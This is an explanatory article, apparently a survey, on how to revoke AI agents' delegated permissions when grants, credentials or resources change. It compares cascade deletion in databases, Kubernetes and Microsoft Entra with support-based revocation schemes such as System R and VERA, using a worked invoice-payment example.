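# Revoking AI agents' permissions when the resources they depend on change

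## How an agent comes to depend on resources it does not control

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often without a person approving each step. To pay an invoice or book a flight, it needs resources that other people control, such as files, databases, accounts, payment services and sometimes other agents. The owners can delete these resources, change them or stop sharing them at any time, including while the agent is halfway through a task. Revocation means withdrawing an agent's permission, or the key it uses to prove that permission, before either expires. This is simple when one agent uses one file, but hard when the agent has passed part of its permission to other agents and some of them have already started work that will finish next week.

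Ordinary software has the same problem in a milder form. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute the difference to when calls are planned. In a conventional distributed system, programmers specify in code which components call each other. An agent chooses each call as results come in, so whoever grants it access usually does so before anyone knows exactly what it will need.

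### From a grant to a tool call

Access begins with a grant, a recorded permission from one party to another to use a resource in stated ways. Zhou and Zhang describe the grant for a task as part of the user's own authority, which the agent receives under conditions and within the organization's policy. They distinguish the grant from an approval, by which a person confirms one sensitive operation or enlarges the grant. They also distinguish it from the list of tools available to the agent, since an agent may have a payment tool but no permission to pay anyone.

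The agent then needs a credential, which it presents to prove a grant. On the web, this is usually handled by OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service access to data at another. For example, a traveller might let a calendar service read their itinerary from an airline. An authorization server issues the calendar service, called the client, an access token, which is a string that represents the traveller's grant. The airline's resource server accepts the token and returns the itinerary. Many access tokens last only minutes, but the client may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens after the traveller has gone offline.

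The same roles appear in the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data. The program that offers the tools is the resource server, the agent's side is the client, and the authorization server may belong to a separate organization. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that a typical deployment may contain a user, a host application, clients, tool servers, authorization servers, and the databases and internal services behind the tool servers that hold the data. A single tool call can depend on all of them. Tabata adds that agents may keep running long after the user's initial interaction, which makes refresh tokens especially important. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and a tool server that communicates with the agent through a local input-output channel should take its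 credentials from its environment, so there may be no authorization server where anyone could revoke them.

The last step is delegation, in which a party that was granted a permission grants it in turn to another. The giver is the parent and the receiver the child. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sorts delegations by their limits. Some have none, and the agent speaks for the person. Others hold only under a condition (such as a region), until a date, for a fixed number of further hand-offs, or if several principals agree. A careful parent lets the child do less than it can do itself.

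The best-known argument for formalizing delegation to agents is *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which holds that anyone who deals with an agent must be able to verify who delegated authority to it and how much. One of their complaints is about Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. When users logged in to sites through it, the browser stored the logins as cookies, which left users with little ability to revoke, limit or audit the access afterwards. They propose extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, its companion standard for logging in. A user would register the agent with an identity provider and sign a delegation token that refers to both the user's identity and a description of the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same work, adds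 that this token should specify when it expires or where to revoke it.

The preprint proposes attaching the limits to resources, in a form that ordinary software can enforce, because a prompt is weak protection. An attacker who tricks the model still cannot make it open a database it has no permission to access. In the preprint's two-agent example, Alice, a project-management agent, forwards a request for financial data to Bob, an accounting agent, along with a description of her own limits. Bob replies with a precise interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and either Alice or the user approves it.

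South and colleagues concede that such a scheme adds friction, may entrench the large identity providers, may mistranslate plain-language permissions and may not scale across many organizations. They answer that even an imperfect system would bring immediate security benefits. That seems right, and orderly revocation requires a record of who authorized whom. But proof that Alice properly authorized Bob to use a dataset does not establish whether Bob should keep it after Alice loses her own access.

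### Deletion, withdrawal and expiry

An agent's call that worked yesterday may fail today because someone deleted the resource, someone withdrew the grant, or the credential stopped working. Each can happen without the other two, but all three can look the same to the agent.

Deleting a file does not by itself remove the permission record that names it, and a token for the service that hosted the file still works for everything else the token covers. Some databases have rules that delete dependent records automatically, but a permission system does this only if someone has built it in. The problem is easiest to see when the deleted resource is itself an agent. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* describes how deleting an agent from a dashboard leaves behind service accounts, tokens and scheduled jobs. The worst case is a token that the agent shared with other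 automations, because nobody can tell which of its permissions belonged to the agent and which belong to programs still running. The article is an opinion piece from a company that sells software for retiring agents, and it offers no measurements, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

Withdrawing permission changes the record of permission, but the file is still there and other people can still read it. A token issued before the withdrawal may also still work. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) explains that this depends on the type of access token. Some tokens are handles that the resource server must check with the authorization server on each use, so it detects a revocation at the next call. Others are self-contained, and the resource server reads the permission from the token without contacting the authorization server.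 A self-contained token can keep working after its grant is revoked, until it expires, unless the operators add a channel between the two servers for immediate revocation. No standard existed for that channel in 2013.

A credential can expire while the grant behind it remains valid. When a token with a 60-second lifetime expires, the client fetches another under the same grant. Deliberately revoking a token may also leave the grant in place, depending on the server's policy. Under the OAuth standard, a server that revokes a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens issued under the same grant, if it supports revoking access tokens. A server that revokes an access token may leave the refresh token valid. Lodderstedt and colleagues saw no interoperability problem in this variation, because clients must handle the sudden loss of a token anyway. It can still be a problem for someone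 trying to shut an agent out, because the same request can end the grant at one server but not at another.

A working credential is therefore poor evidence that an agent still has permission. Zhou and Zhang add that another agent may have spent all the money the user authorized for the task, or an earlier attempt at the same purchase may already have gone through. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) similarly distinguishes the maximum authority a delegation grants from the part the agent can currently use. On that view, a security alert might suspend an agent's access while its grant and token both remain valid.

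In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examine the signals an operator might rely on to tell whether work under way has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation means some endpoint accepted the request to stop, or tried to act on it. A process exit means one process ended. A token revocation means the issuer no longer honours that token. All of these can be true while a message in another provider's queue could still trigger a payment.

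Two further papers call for safeguards that the OAuth rules above do not guarantee. *Delegation Rights* (2026) holds that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop pending automated execution, and that users should be able to revoke permissions without closing the underlying account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that in long chains of delegation, a change of permission must interrupt agents in the middle of a task, because a check at the start is too early.

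### The invoice example

Suppose a company grants payment authority to two agents, one for finance and one for procurement. Both delegate to an invoice agent, which matches bills to orders. The invoice agent delegates to a payment agent, which sends the money.

- company → finance agent → invoice agent → payment agent
- company → procurement agent → invoice agent → payment agent

The invoice agent reads a folder of supplier records. It holds a 60-second token for a payment tool, renews the token as needed, and keeps notes on what it has read. The payment agent has scheduled a payment for Friday. On Tuesday the company withdraws the finance agent's grant to the invoice agent. On Wednesday an employee deletes the supplier folder.

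*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) analyses a graph of this shape, in which two parents share a child that has a child of its own. Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and found agents with more than one parent in 13 of them. This shows that sharing arises in runnable workflows, but not how common it is in companies.

On Tuesday afternoon, the invoice agent still has the procurement agent's grant. If the company meant the two grants as alternatives, the invoice agent should perhaps carry on within the limits of the remaining grant. But the company may have meant to require both, with finance vouching for the money and procurement for the order, in which case losing either grant should stop the agent. The arrows are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone must have recorded the support sets, which are the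 smallest combinations of grants and resources that suffice for the access.

The payment agent never dealt with the finance agent. Its authority comes through the invoice agent, so its position on Tuesday follows from the answer just given, provided it receives notice of the withdrawal. That is far from certain if the payment agent runs at a bank or another outside provider.

Whatever the company decides, a self-contained token that the invoice agent obtained just before the withdrawal can work for up to another minute. Renewal matters more, because the authorization server must then determine which grant the new token rests on. If it still accepts the finance agent's grant, the withdrawal has no effect.

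After Wednesday's deletion, the invoice agent can no longer read the folder, but its token still works and the terms of its payment authority don't refer to the folder. Its notes may contain the suppliers' bank details. The employee may have been clearing out duplicates, in which case stopping payments would be an overreaction, or the company may have found false account numbers in the folder, in which case nobody should pay from the notes. The deletion looks the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from it whether to use the notes. The payment agent scheduled Friday's payment before any of this happened, and that payment remains on the schedule.

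### Four answers and two errors

One answer is a cascade, which removes all access that depended on what is gone. It would stop both the invoice agent and the payment agent on Tuesday. A narrower rule removes access only when it has lost all its support, so both agents keep working if the procurement agent's grant is enough by itself. With leases, access ends at a stated time unless someone renews it, so the company only has to stop renewing the access it no longer wants. A company can also put a gate outside the agent that every action must pass before it takes effect, and check there on Friday whether the payment is still authorized.

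Any of these can go wrong in two ways, and Liu and colleagues define an exact measure for each. Let *S* be the set of agents that should lose access, and *M* the set that actually lose it under a given mechanism. Over-revocation is the number of agents in *M* but not in *S*, which lose access they should have kept. Under-revocation is the number in *S* but not in *M*, which keep access they should have lost. Liu and colleagues class the first as a failure of availability and correctness, and the second as a failure of security.

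If the company meant its two grants as alternatives, *S* is empty on Tuesday, and a cascade that stops the invoice agent and the payment agent over-revokes by two. If the company required both grants together, the same cascade makes no error. If instead the procurement agent had never delegated anything and the payment agent ran at a bank, the invoice and payment agents would both belong in *S*. A withdrawal that reached only the company's own systems would then under-revoke by one, because the payment agent, which sends the money, would stay active. Both measures depend on *S*, and only the company's intention determines *S*.

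## The case for removing everything that depended on the deleted resource

A cascade removes all access that depended on the deleted resource, so no one has to work out what the company intended. The rule comes from databases, and the systems that apply it to agents share its convenience and its problems.

### Rows that refer to other rows

In a relational database, a row in one table can refer to a row in another. An appointments table, for example, might hold an identifier for each person instead of repeating their name and address. If someone deletes the row for a person who still has appointments, those appointments would refer to a row that no longer exists, so the database's designer decides in advance what should happen.

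The PostgreSQL wiki's *Referential Integrity Tutorial & Hacking the Referential Integrity tables* lists what a database can do when a user tries to delete a row that other rows refer to. By default, the database rejects the deletion. Under the CASCADE rule, it deletes the dependent rows and then the row itself. It can also blank the reference or replace it with a default value. In the tutorial's example, deleting Maria also deletes her appointment. Deleting Jeff fails because a table of tasks also refers to him and that link has no cascade. One such link blocks the whole deletion, even if every other link would allow it.

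In the invoice example, the terms of the payment grant don't mention the supplier folder, so none of these rules would apply on Wednesday. Suppose the company had recorded the grant as a row that refers to the folder. Under the default rule, the employee could not delete the folder until someone changed or ended the grant. That seems the best outcome here, because a person would have to find out whether the folder was a duplicate or held false account numbers. But the rule only works for resources the company controls, so it could not stop an outside supplier from closing its own database.

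A cascade would remove the invoice agent's payment grant along with the folder, and then the payment agent's grant, which came from the invoice agent's. If the database blanked the reference instead, the invoice agent's grant would survive with no folder attached, and the agent could keep approving payments from its notes with nothing to check them against. A default value could point the agent to an archived copy, which would help if the employee was deleting duplicates but not if the archive has the same false numbers.

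### Programs that own other programs

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software on clusters of machines, applies a similar idea to running programs. Many of its objects have owner references, which record the objects they depend on. The documentation page *Garbage Collection* describes three ways to handle dependents when someone deletes their owner. By default, Kubernetes deletes the owner immediately and cleans up the dependents in the background. In a foreground deletion, it marks the owner for deletion, deletes the dependents it knows about and then removes the owner. An operator can also choose to leave the dependents running as orphans.

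Suppose the company deletes the invoice agent, and the payment agent is its dependent. Background deletion would leave the payment agent running for a while after the invoice agent was gone. Foreground deletion would remove the payment agent first, which is the better order when the dependent can send money. But even then, the owner can disappear before a dependent created during the deletion, because the controller may not have detected the new object yet. An agent that starts helpers as it works could easily create one during that time.

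Kubernetes is also less quick to delete than a database when a dependent has several owners. A database row that refers to two parents, both with the CASCADE rule, is deleted when either parent is. Kubernetes deletes a dependent only after verifying that all its owners are absent. If the invoice agent had both the finance agent and the procurement agent as owners, losing the finance agent would not remove it. That is right if the company meant either agent's grant to be enough, but if it required both, the invoice agent keeps permissions it should have lost.

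### Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra is a directory where companies keep accounts for their employees and software, and it now gives AI agents their own identities. A company creates these identities from an agent identity blueprint, which Microsoft describes as a template for agents of the same type and a container for managing them. A principal represents the blueprint in the directory. Each agent identity is a child of that principal, and an agent may also have a paired user account.

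Microsoft describes a cascade that begins when an administrator deletes the blueprint or its principal, which moves the deleted object to a recycle bin. A background task, which may start hours or days later, then soft-deletes all the child agent identities and their user accounts, moving them to the recycle bin too. The task writes a separate audit log entry for each child it deletes, under the name "Delete Agent Identities Task". Administrators have 30 days to restore the deleted objects before Entra deletes them permanently.

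If an administrator restores the principal before that task runs, the children are unaffected. Afterwards, restoring the principal brings back only the principal, and the administrator must restore each child individually. According to Microsoft's instructions, the recycle bin has no filter for agent identities, so the administrator must find the right ones among all the deleted principals by identifier or name. Some blueprints have up to 250 agents, which would make this slow. A separate backup service may help. According to Microsoft (2026), it backs up the directory daily, including agent objects, and lets the administrator restore only chosen types of object or specific objects.

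The documentation is inconsistent about whether deleting an agent also removes its user accounts. The page on deletion includes them in the clean-up, but Microsoft's FAQ says they stay in the directory, unable to authenticate but not shown as disabled or deleted, until an administrator removes them manually. Anyone who relies on the cascade should check whether the accounts are gone.

It is less clear what an agent can do between the deletion of its blueprint and the clean-up. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports that, in the firm's tests, only the blueprint could hold credentials such as secrets and certificates. To act as one of its agents, the blueprint authenticates with its own credential and obtains an exchange token for that agent. This suggests that a deleted blueprint's agents can't obtain new tokens, even before the clean-up reaches them.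 But a token an agent already holds might keep working until it expires.

Entra's cascade also differs from the invoice example because it follows the parent-child link between a blueprint and the agents made from it. Delegating a task to another agent does not create such a link in the directory. If the company made the finance agent and the invoice agent from separate blueprints, deleting the finance agent's blueprint would leave the invoice agent in place. If it made the invoice agent and a travel-booking agent from the same blueprint, deleting that blueprint would remove both.

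### Cascades of tokens

The OAuth revocation standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues describes a smaller cascade. When a client sends a token to the server's revocation endpoint, the server can revoke at most that token, the grant behind it, and the other tokens based on that grant. For the invoice agent, this covers its 60-second token and the refresh token that renews it, but not the payment agent's token if that depends on a further grant made by the invoice agent.

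The endpoint is mainly for programs to revoke their own tokens, for instance when a user logs out or uninstalls the program. The server accepts a request only from the client to which it issued the token, so to shut out an agent that refused to cooperate, the company would have to withdraw the grant at the authorization server instead. Even then, as Lodderstedt and colleagues note, an invalidation may reach some servers before others.

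*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes the most explicit cascade for delegated access. It is an individual internet-draft from July 2026, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and is not an adopted standard.

Sweeney's design keeps the user's real credentials in a vault on a delegation server and gives agents only delegation tokens. To use a service, an agent presents its token to the server, which makes the call and returns the result. When one agent delegates to another, the server checks that the new permissions are narrower than the old ones, issues a child token and signs a receipt linking the child token to its parent. Because every call and delegation passes through the server, it can trace everything that came from a given token.

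When a user revokes a token, the server must invalidate it within one second and all its descendants within five. It must reject any call in progress that uses a revoked token, write the revocation to a permanent log, and report how many tokens it invalidated. Sweeney also recommends a token lifetime of 15 minutes and at most five levels of delegation, because longer chains are harder to revoke and audit. The draft includes no measurements to show whether a server can meet the deadlines with many agents. Meeting them also requires the server to be involved in every call, which makes it a bottleneck and an attractive target.

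In this scheme each token has a single parent, so the invoice agent would hold one token from the finance agent and another from the procurement agent. On Tuesday, the server would invalidate the first and any payment token derived from it. If the company meant the grants as alternatives, the invoice agent could derive a new payment token from the procurement agent's grant, and the interruption might last only seconds. If the company required both grants, the procurement token should stop working too. A cascade of agents would revoke it, but a cascade of tokens would leave it valid.

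Entra starts a cascade when someone deletes a blueprint or its principal, OAuth when it receives a request about a token, and Sweeney's system when a user revokes a delegation. None of these agent systems starts one when an employee deletes a folder, so to withdraw payment authority on Wednesday, the company would itself have to connect the folder to the grant.

### Why remove everything

The first reason is simplicity. To run a cascade, the company only needs to know where each grant came from. It doesn't need to know which combinations of grants would have been enough, which people rarely record. The result is also easy to predict, which matters to an administrator deciding under pressure.

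The errors of a cascade are also easier to notice. If the invoice agent loses access it should have kept, its calls fail and somebody complains about an unpaid bill, but nobody may notice that it kept access it should have lost until the money is missing. For agents that can make payments or delete data, a company could reasonably accept several unnecessary interruptions to prevent one unauthorized action. The argument is weaker for an agent that is dangerous to interrupt, such as one that watches for fraud.

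The case is even stronger in a security incident. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can access every agent identity associated with it, including those in other organizations' directories. After such an attack, the defenders have no good reason to trust any of the blueprint's agents, and checking which ones should keep their access could give the attacker more time to act.

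*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), another individual draft, applies the same reasoning to human users. It describes an endpoint that a security tool or identity provider could use to ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. The server would have to revoke the refresh tokens and make the user log in again before issuing new ones. It should also invalidate access tokens, but this is optional because self-contained tokens may be impossible to recall. Parecki concedes that the endpoint creates a new way to attack a service, since whoever controls it can log people out of everything.

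The last reason is that nobody else removes the leftover access. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reports figures from the 2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report by Arrakis Security, a security vendor that examined thousands of agents in its customers' production environments over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, a web address that triggers the agent without checking who sent the request. Tal Baron, the company's chief executive, says nobody removes an agent's access when people stop using it, which he blames on a lack of ownership.

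*The Agentic Pulse*, a report by another vendor, Token Security, found a similar pattern in chatbots that users had connected to company systems, such as custom GPTs. Of these chatbots, 65.4% had never been used but still had active access. The data come from the firm's customers, and the report does not give a sample size. Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, told Help Net Security that many companies treat agents as disposable experiments, and that the business users who create them often leave it unclear who is responsible for them.

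A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, supports the same conclusion. It collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026, and only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents. Token Security commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it is not independent support for that firm's own figures.

All of this evidence comes from companies that sell products to fix the problem, and their customers may not resemble other firms. The 60-day figure also includes some agents that are working as planned, since an agent that runs once a quarter would count as dormant about a third of the time. Quarterly schedules can't explain the agents idle for 180 days, so the problem is probably real even if the percentages don't carry over to other companies.

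However, the figures support a cascade less than they first appear to, because a cascade starts only when somebody deletes or revokes the parent, and the complaint is that nobody does. When a sales manager creates a chatbot and forgets it, its grant is intact and everything above it still exists. Access that expired unless someone renewed it would remove the chatbot's access, whereas a cascade would do nothing until someone deleted or revoked the parent. A cascade can still make a rare clean-up thorough, because whoever deletes a blueprint doesn't have to find all its agents by hand.

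Token Security found that 51% of these chatbots' external actions used hard-coded credentials instead of OAuth. These credentials are often ordinary keys that somebody pasted into the chatbot's settings. Revoking OAuth tokens would not affect them, and deleting the chatbot's identity might not either.

### What a cascade costs

Removing everything that depended on a deleted resource also stops agents that were doing nothing wrong. If one agent out of 200 misbehaves and an administrator deletes their blueprint, the other 199 stop too. Liu and colleagues measure this over-revocation. Microsoft advises administrators to consider disabling agents before deleting them. A disabled agent can't authenticate, but its record stays in the directory, which makes the decision easier to reverse. It is harder to decide whether access should return automatically when someone restores a deleted parent. Entra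 doesn't return it automatically once the clean-up has run.

The person who starts a cascade may not know how far it will go. Cockroach Labs warns in its database documentation that a cascade does not list the objects it drops or updates. Sweeney's server reports how many tokens it invalidated, but only afterwards. A system could instead list what the cascade would affect and ask for confirmation first, except in an emergency. It could also use the database rule that saved Jeff, so that a cascade removes temporary helpers without asking but stops for a decision when it reaches an agent that runs the payroll.

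The second drawback is delay. If the company deleted a blueprint on Wednesday afternoon and the clean-up took two days, the payment agent's identity could still exist when Friday's payment was due. An administrator who needs to stop the agents quickly can disable them first and delete them later. Parecki's draft also allows a delay, because the server's success response means only that revocation has begun. The server can notify the caller when revocation is complete, but the draft doesn't require it. Even after a cascade has removed access, work already under way, such as a payment in a bank's queue, may continue.

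Finally, a cascade reaches only the dependents that its own system records. Entra's clean-up would miss a payment agent that runs at a bank under an account the bank issued. The company would have to ask the bank to end the access, and the bank might act late or not at all.

Ownership that crosses a boundary can cause Kubernetes to delete an object too early or never delete it. Kubernetes divides a cluster into namespaces, and an object in one namespace can't have an owner in another. If someone records such an owner anyway, Kubernetes treats it as absent and may delete the dependent object even though the owner is still running. If an object that belongs to the whole cluster names an owner inside one namespace, the garbage collector can't remove that object at all. Two companies linking their agents' permissions would need to agree on what to do when one of them can't tell whether the other's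 grant still exists. If they treat silence as a withdrawal, a network fault could stop every payment agent at the bank, and if they treat it as consent, a payment agent whose grant has been withdrawn keeps its access until the withdrawal message arrives.

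## The case for removing only the access that has lost all its support

A cascade that stops the invoice agent on Tuesday also removes the access that the procurement agent granted, although nobody revoked that grant. The narrower rule avoids this by removing access only when it has lost all its support. This rule also comes from databases, where its designers ran into many of the difficulties it now causes for agents.

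### As if the grant had never happened

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) described the rule for System R, a database that IBM was then developing. A table's creator held every privilege on it, such as reading it or inserting rows, and could grant any of these privileges to other users, with or without the option to grant them further.

Griffiths and Wade defined revocation to mean that the permission records should end up as if the revoked grant had never occurred. Suppose A lets X read a table and insert rows, and B separately lets X read it. If A revokes both privileges, X can no longer insert rows but can still read the table, because B's grant would have existed anyway. If X had granted Y the right to insert rows, Y loses it too, because X could not have granted that right without A's grant.

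It is hard to tell whether X's remaining support is independent of A. X may have granted a privilege to Y, who then granted it back to X. X now has grants from both A and Y, but once A revokes its grant, X's and Y's privileges depend only on each other. The system could trace every chain of grants from X back to the table's creator and remove X's privilege if all of them pass through A.

Griffiths and Wade found a way to avoid the tracing. System R stamps each grant with a higher number than the one before. When X loses a grant, the system finds the earliest grant of the same privilege that X still holds, revokes every grant of that privilege X made before it, and repeats the procedure for each user who lost a grant. In one of their examples, X has granted a privilege to Y and Z, and Y has granted it back to X in a grant stamped 15. When A revokes its grant to X, the first pass removes X's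 grant to Y but leaves the one to Z, because Y's grant to X still seems to support it. The second pass removes Y's grant to X, and the third removes X's grant to Z.

The timestamps also affect users who are not in a loop. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, give an example in which D receives a privilege from B at time 40 and from C at time 60. D grants it to E at time 50 and to F at time 70, and E grants it to G at time 80. When B revokes its grant, D still has the privilege from C, and F keeps it too. But E loses it because D granted it to E before receiving it from C, and G loses it too because G received it from E.

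In the invoice example, the payment agent would therefore keep its access on Tuesday only if the procurement agent's grant came before the invoice agent delegated to the payment agent. If the grant came later, the payment agent would lose its access, even though the invoice agent could immediately delegate to it again.

System R recorded only one grant of each kind between the same two users and ignored later duplicates. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed that under the original design the system might deny someone a privilege they should have. The invoice agents can illustrate how this happens:

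- At time 10, the finance agent grants payment authority to the invoice agent.
- At time 20, the invoice agent delegates to the payment agent.
- At time 30, the procurement agent grants the same authority to the invoice agent.
- At time 40, the invoice agent delegates to the payment agent again, and the system ignores this as a duplicate.

When the company withdraws the finance agent's grant, the invoice agent's earliest remaining support dates from time 30. The system therefore revokes the delegation made at time 20, and the payment agent loses its access. But if the finance agent had never granted anything, the delegation at time 40 would have been valid, so the payment agent should have kept its access. Fagin's modified design records multiple grants between the same two users, and he proved that it gives the correct result.

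### Why someone revokes

Griffiths and Wade saw that their rule could defeat the intent of the person revoking. Suppose A grants a privilege to X so that X can pass it to Y, who is next in a chain of management. A would expect Y to lose it when A revokes the grant, but an earlier grant from B to X can preserve Y's access, and A cannot examine X's other grants to check for this. They therefore let users attach a label to a grant. When A revokes a labelled grant to X, the system also revokes whatever X granted under that label, unless X holds the same labelled grant from an independent source.

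The finance agent could label its grant "finance budget", and the invoice agent could use the same label when it delegates to the payment agent. On Tuesday, the payment agent would lose its access, but the invoice agent would keep the procurement agent's grant. Labels would suit an agent that does separate jobs for separate departments, as long as it applies the right label each time it delegates.

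Other database systems handled revocation differently, and in 2001 Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues sorted the variants in *Revocations: a Classification*. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, explain its three dimensions:

- **Propagation** is how far the revocation spreads. A local revocation affects only the direct recipient, while a global one also affects everyone the recipient authorized.
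- **Dominance** concerns permissions the recipient holds from other givers. A weak revocation leaves them in place, and a strong one removes them if those givers depend on the person revoking.
- **Resilience** is whether the revocation lasts. A delete removes the grant, so another giver can restore the access later. A negative revocation adds a prohibition that overrides existing and future grants until someone lifts it.

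Two choices in each of three dimensions give eight kinds of revocation. *The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation* (2019), a technical report, specifies all eight formally, so a program can compute the system's state after a given action. Before revoking anything, an administrator could use such a program to see who would lose access.

When the finance and procurement agents have both granted the invoice agent access, a weak revocation of the finance agent's grant leaves the procurement agent's grant in place. If the company carries out a strong revocation against the invoice agent, it removes both grants, because the procurement agent's authority also comes from the company. The finance agent could not remove both, because the procurement agent does not depend on the finance agent.

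Bertino and colleagues designed local revocation for organizations where people change jobs. When someone is promoted, a global revocation deletes every permission they granted in their old job, and those permissions must then be reissued. Local revocation instead rewrites them as if the revoker had granted them. If the finance agent revoked the invoice agent's permission locally, the records would show that the finance agent granted the payment agent's permission directly. The finance agent would then be responsible for a delegation it never made, so Bertino and colleagues suggest telling the revoker about such changes or logging who made the original grant.

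A negative authorization, or prohibition, on the invoice agent would block the permissions it received from both givers but leave the grants on record. The grants would work again once the company lifted the prohibition, so a prohibition is a good way to suspend an agent temporarily. However, in this model a prohibition does not spread to permissions the blocked agent has already granted. The payment agent could therefore keep paying while the invoice agent was suspended, unless the company blocked the payment agent too.

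Cramer and Casini argue that the right choice depends on the reason for revoking. It makes sense to keep the permissions an employee granted if the employee is moving to another post, but to delete them if the employee abused their rights. Cramer and Casini also found faults in the 2001 definitions. In one of their examples, A authorizes both B and C, and then makes a strong global deletion of B's rights. C is unaffected if B has granted it nothing. But if B has also authorized C, C loses its access entirely, even though A authorized it directly, so the additional grant leaves C worse off.

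Another of Cramer and Casini's examples could matter more for agents. A user with the right to make strong revocations deletes someone else's permission, and the owner later decides that this user is untrustworthy. Taking away the user's right to revoke does not restore the permission. If an attacker took over an agent with this right, the company would have to find and restore every grant the agent had deleted. Cramer and Casini would instead implement all strong revocations as prohibitions, which can lapse when the person who imposed them loses the right to do so.

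### VERA and the surviving path

Liu and colleagues apply the narrower rule to agents in VERA. They represent the agents as nodes in a graph, with an edge from each agent to every agent it has delegated authority to. Some nodes are roots, whose authority everyone accepts from the start. A path from a root to an agent is valid if every delegation on it has a genuine signature and has not been revoked. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one valid path to it remains.

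Write reach(*G*) for the set of nodes that can be reached from a root by following the edges. If someone withdraws a single delegation *e*, the agents that should lose authority are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) ∖ reach(*G* ∖ {*e*}),

which means those that a root could reach before the withdrawal but cannot reach after it. An agent is in this set exactly when every path from a root to it uses *e*. If some path avoids *e*, that path survives and so does the agent's authority, and if no path avoids *e*, removing *e* cuts the agent off. A program can compute the set by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without it.

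On Tuesday, the company is the root and *e* is the delegation from the finance agent to the invoice agent. Before the withdrawal, the company can reach all four agents. Afterwards, it can still reach all four: the finance and procurement agents directly, the invoice agent through the procurement agent, and the payment agent through the invoice agent. *T*(*e*) is therefore empty, and no agent loses access. A tree cascade, which removes the child and everything below it, would remove the invoice and payment agents.

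VERA's rule is more lenient than System R's because it ignores the order of the delegations. In the example from Bertino and colleagues, E and G lose the privilege under System R when B revokes, but nobody loses it under VERA because a path still runs to E and G through C and D. Zhu and Wang note that current paths can be too little to decide a case when the correct result depends on the history of authorization. Ignoring the order seems a reasonable simplification for agents that can quickly delegate again. It is riskier if the invoice agent hired the payment agent for a job that only the finance agent had authorized.

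#### When the graph crosses organizations

Suppose again that the procurement agent never delegated anything and the payment agent runs at a bank. *T*(*e*) then contains both the invoice agent and the payment agent, but a cascade through the company's own records doesn't reach the payment agent. Liu and colleagues argue that many existing systems have this limitation. For example, deleting a role binding in Kubernetes affects only the binding's own namespace.

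In VERA, the bank can check the result without consulting a central server. The organization that runs the parent signs each delegation. The organization that runs the child then signs a complete list of the delegations the child has accepted. When the company withdraws a delegation, it can send the bank a list of agents that lose authority, with evidence for three things:

1. For every agent that keeps its authority, there is a path of signed, unrevoked delegations from a root.
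2. For every agent that loses its authority, any unrevoked delegation it has accepted comes from another agent that also loses its authority.
3. No agent is on both lists, and together the lists match a signed roster of all the agents that had authority before the withdrawal.

The second condition rules out any valid path to a losing agent, because such a path would have to enter the losing group from outside. The signed lists of accepted delegations guard against a dishonest proof. If someone tried to shut down the invoice agent by leaving out the procurement agent's delegation, the proof would not match the invoice agent's own list. The prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind in one test and all 260 omissions in another.

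On generated graphs of 2,000 agents, the prototype took about 2 milliseconds to work out who should lose authority and just under half a second to check the proof. The recipient does this work when it learns of a revocation, not at every tool call. The proof was roughly two-thirds the size of the full signed graph, so exact revocation still requires a lot of stored evidence. The design also assumes that no organization signs conflicting statements about its own agents.

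### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose the company decides to stop the invoice agent and withdraws both delegations to it. One server handles the withdrawal of the finance agent's delegation and another handles the procurement agent's, both using that morning's graph. The first server still finds a path to the invoice agent through the procurement agent, and the second finds one through the finance agent, so neither removes any access.

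Combining the two answers therefore still gives an empty set. But with both delegations gone, no edge leads to the invoice agent from anywhere, and the payment agent's only path ran through the invoice agent. The correct set is

*T*({finance → invoice, procurement → invoice}) = {invoice agent, payment agent}.

Each server computed the right answer to its own request, but two agents kept access they should have lost. This proves that working out several withdrawals separately and combining the results doesn't always give the right answer.

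The error disappears if the second server starts from the graph left by the first withdrawal. The first withdrawal then removes no agents, and the second removes both. The error can occur when servers process the requests in parallel or from an old copy of the graph. Liu and colleagues recommend that a revocation system accept a whole set of withdrawals and compute the result once. They expect the problem to arise when a company shuts down a project, rolls back a policy or responds to a stolen key, situations in which it is important not to leave agents running by mistake.

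They also tested how often handling each withdrawal separately gives the wrong result. In 200 random graphs of 80 nodes, they chose nearly 40,000 sets of two to four delegations leading to the same agent and withdrew each set. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. It missed only 0.24 agents per set on average, but five in the worst case. Because the delegations in each set led to the same agent, ordinary pairs of withdrawals would probably cause fewer errors.

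### How strong the evidence is

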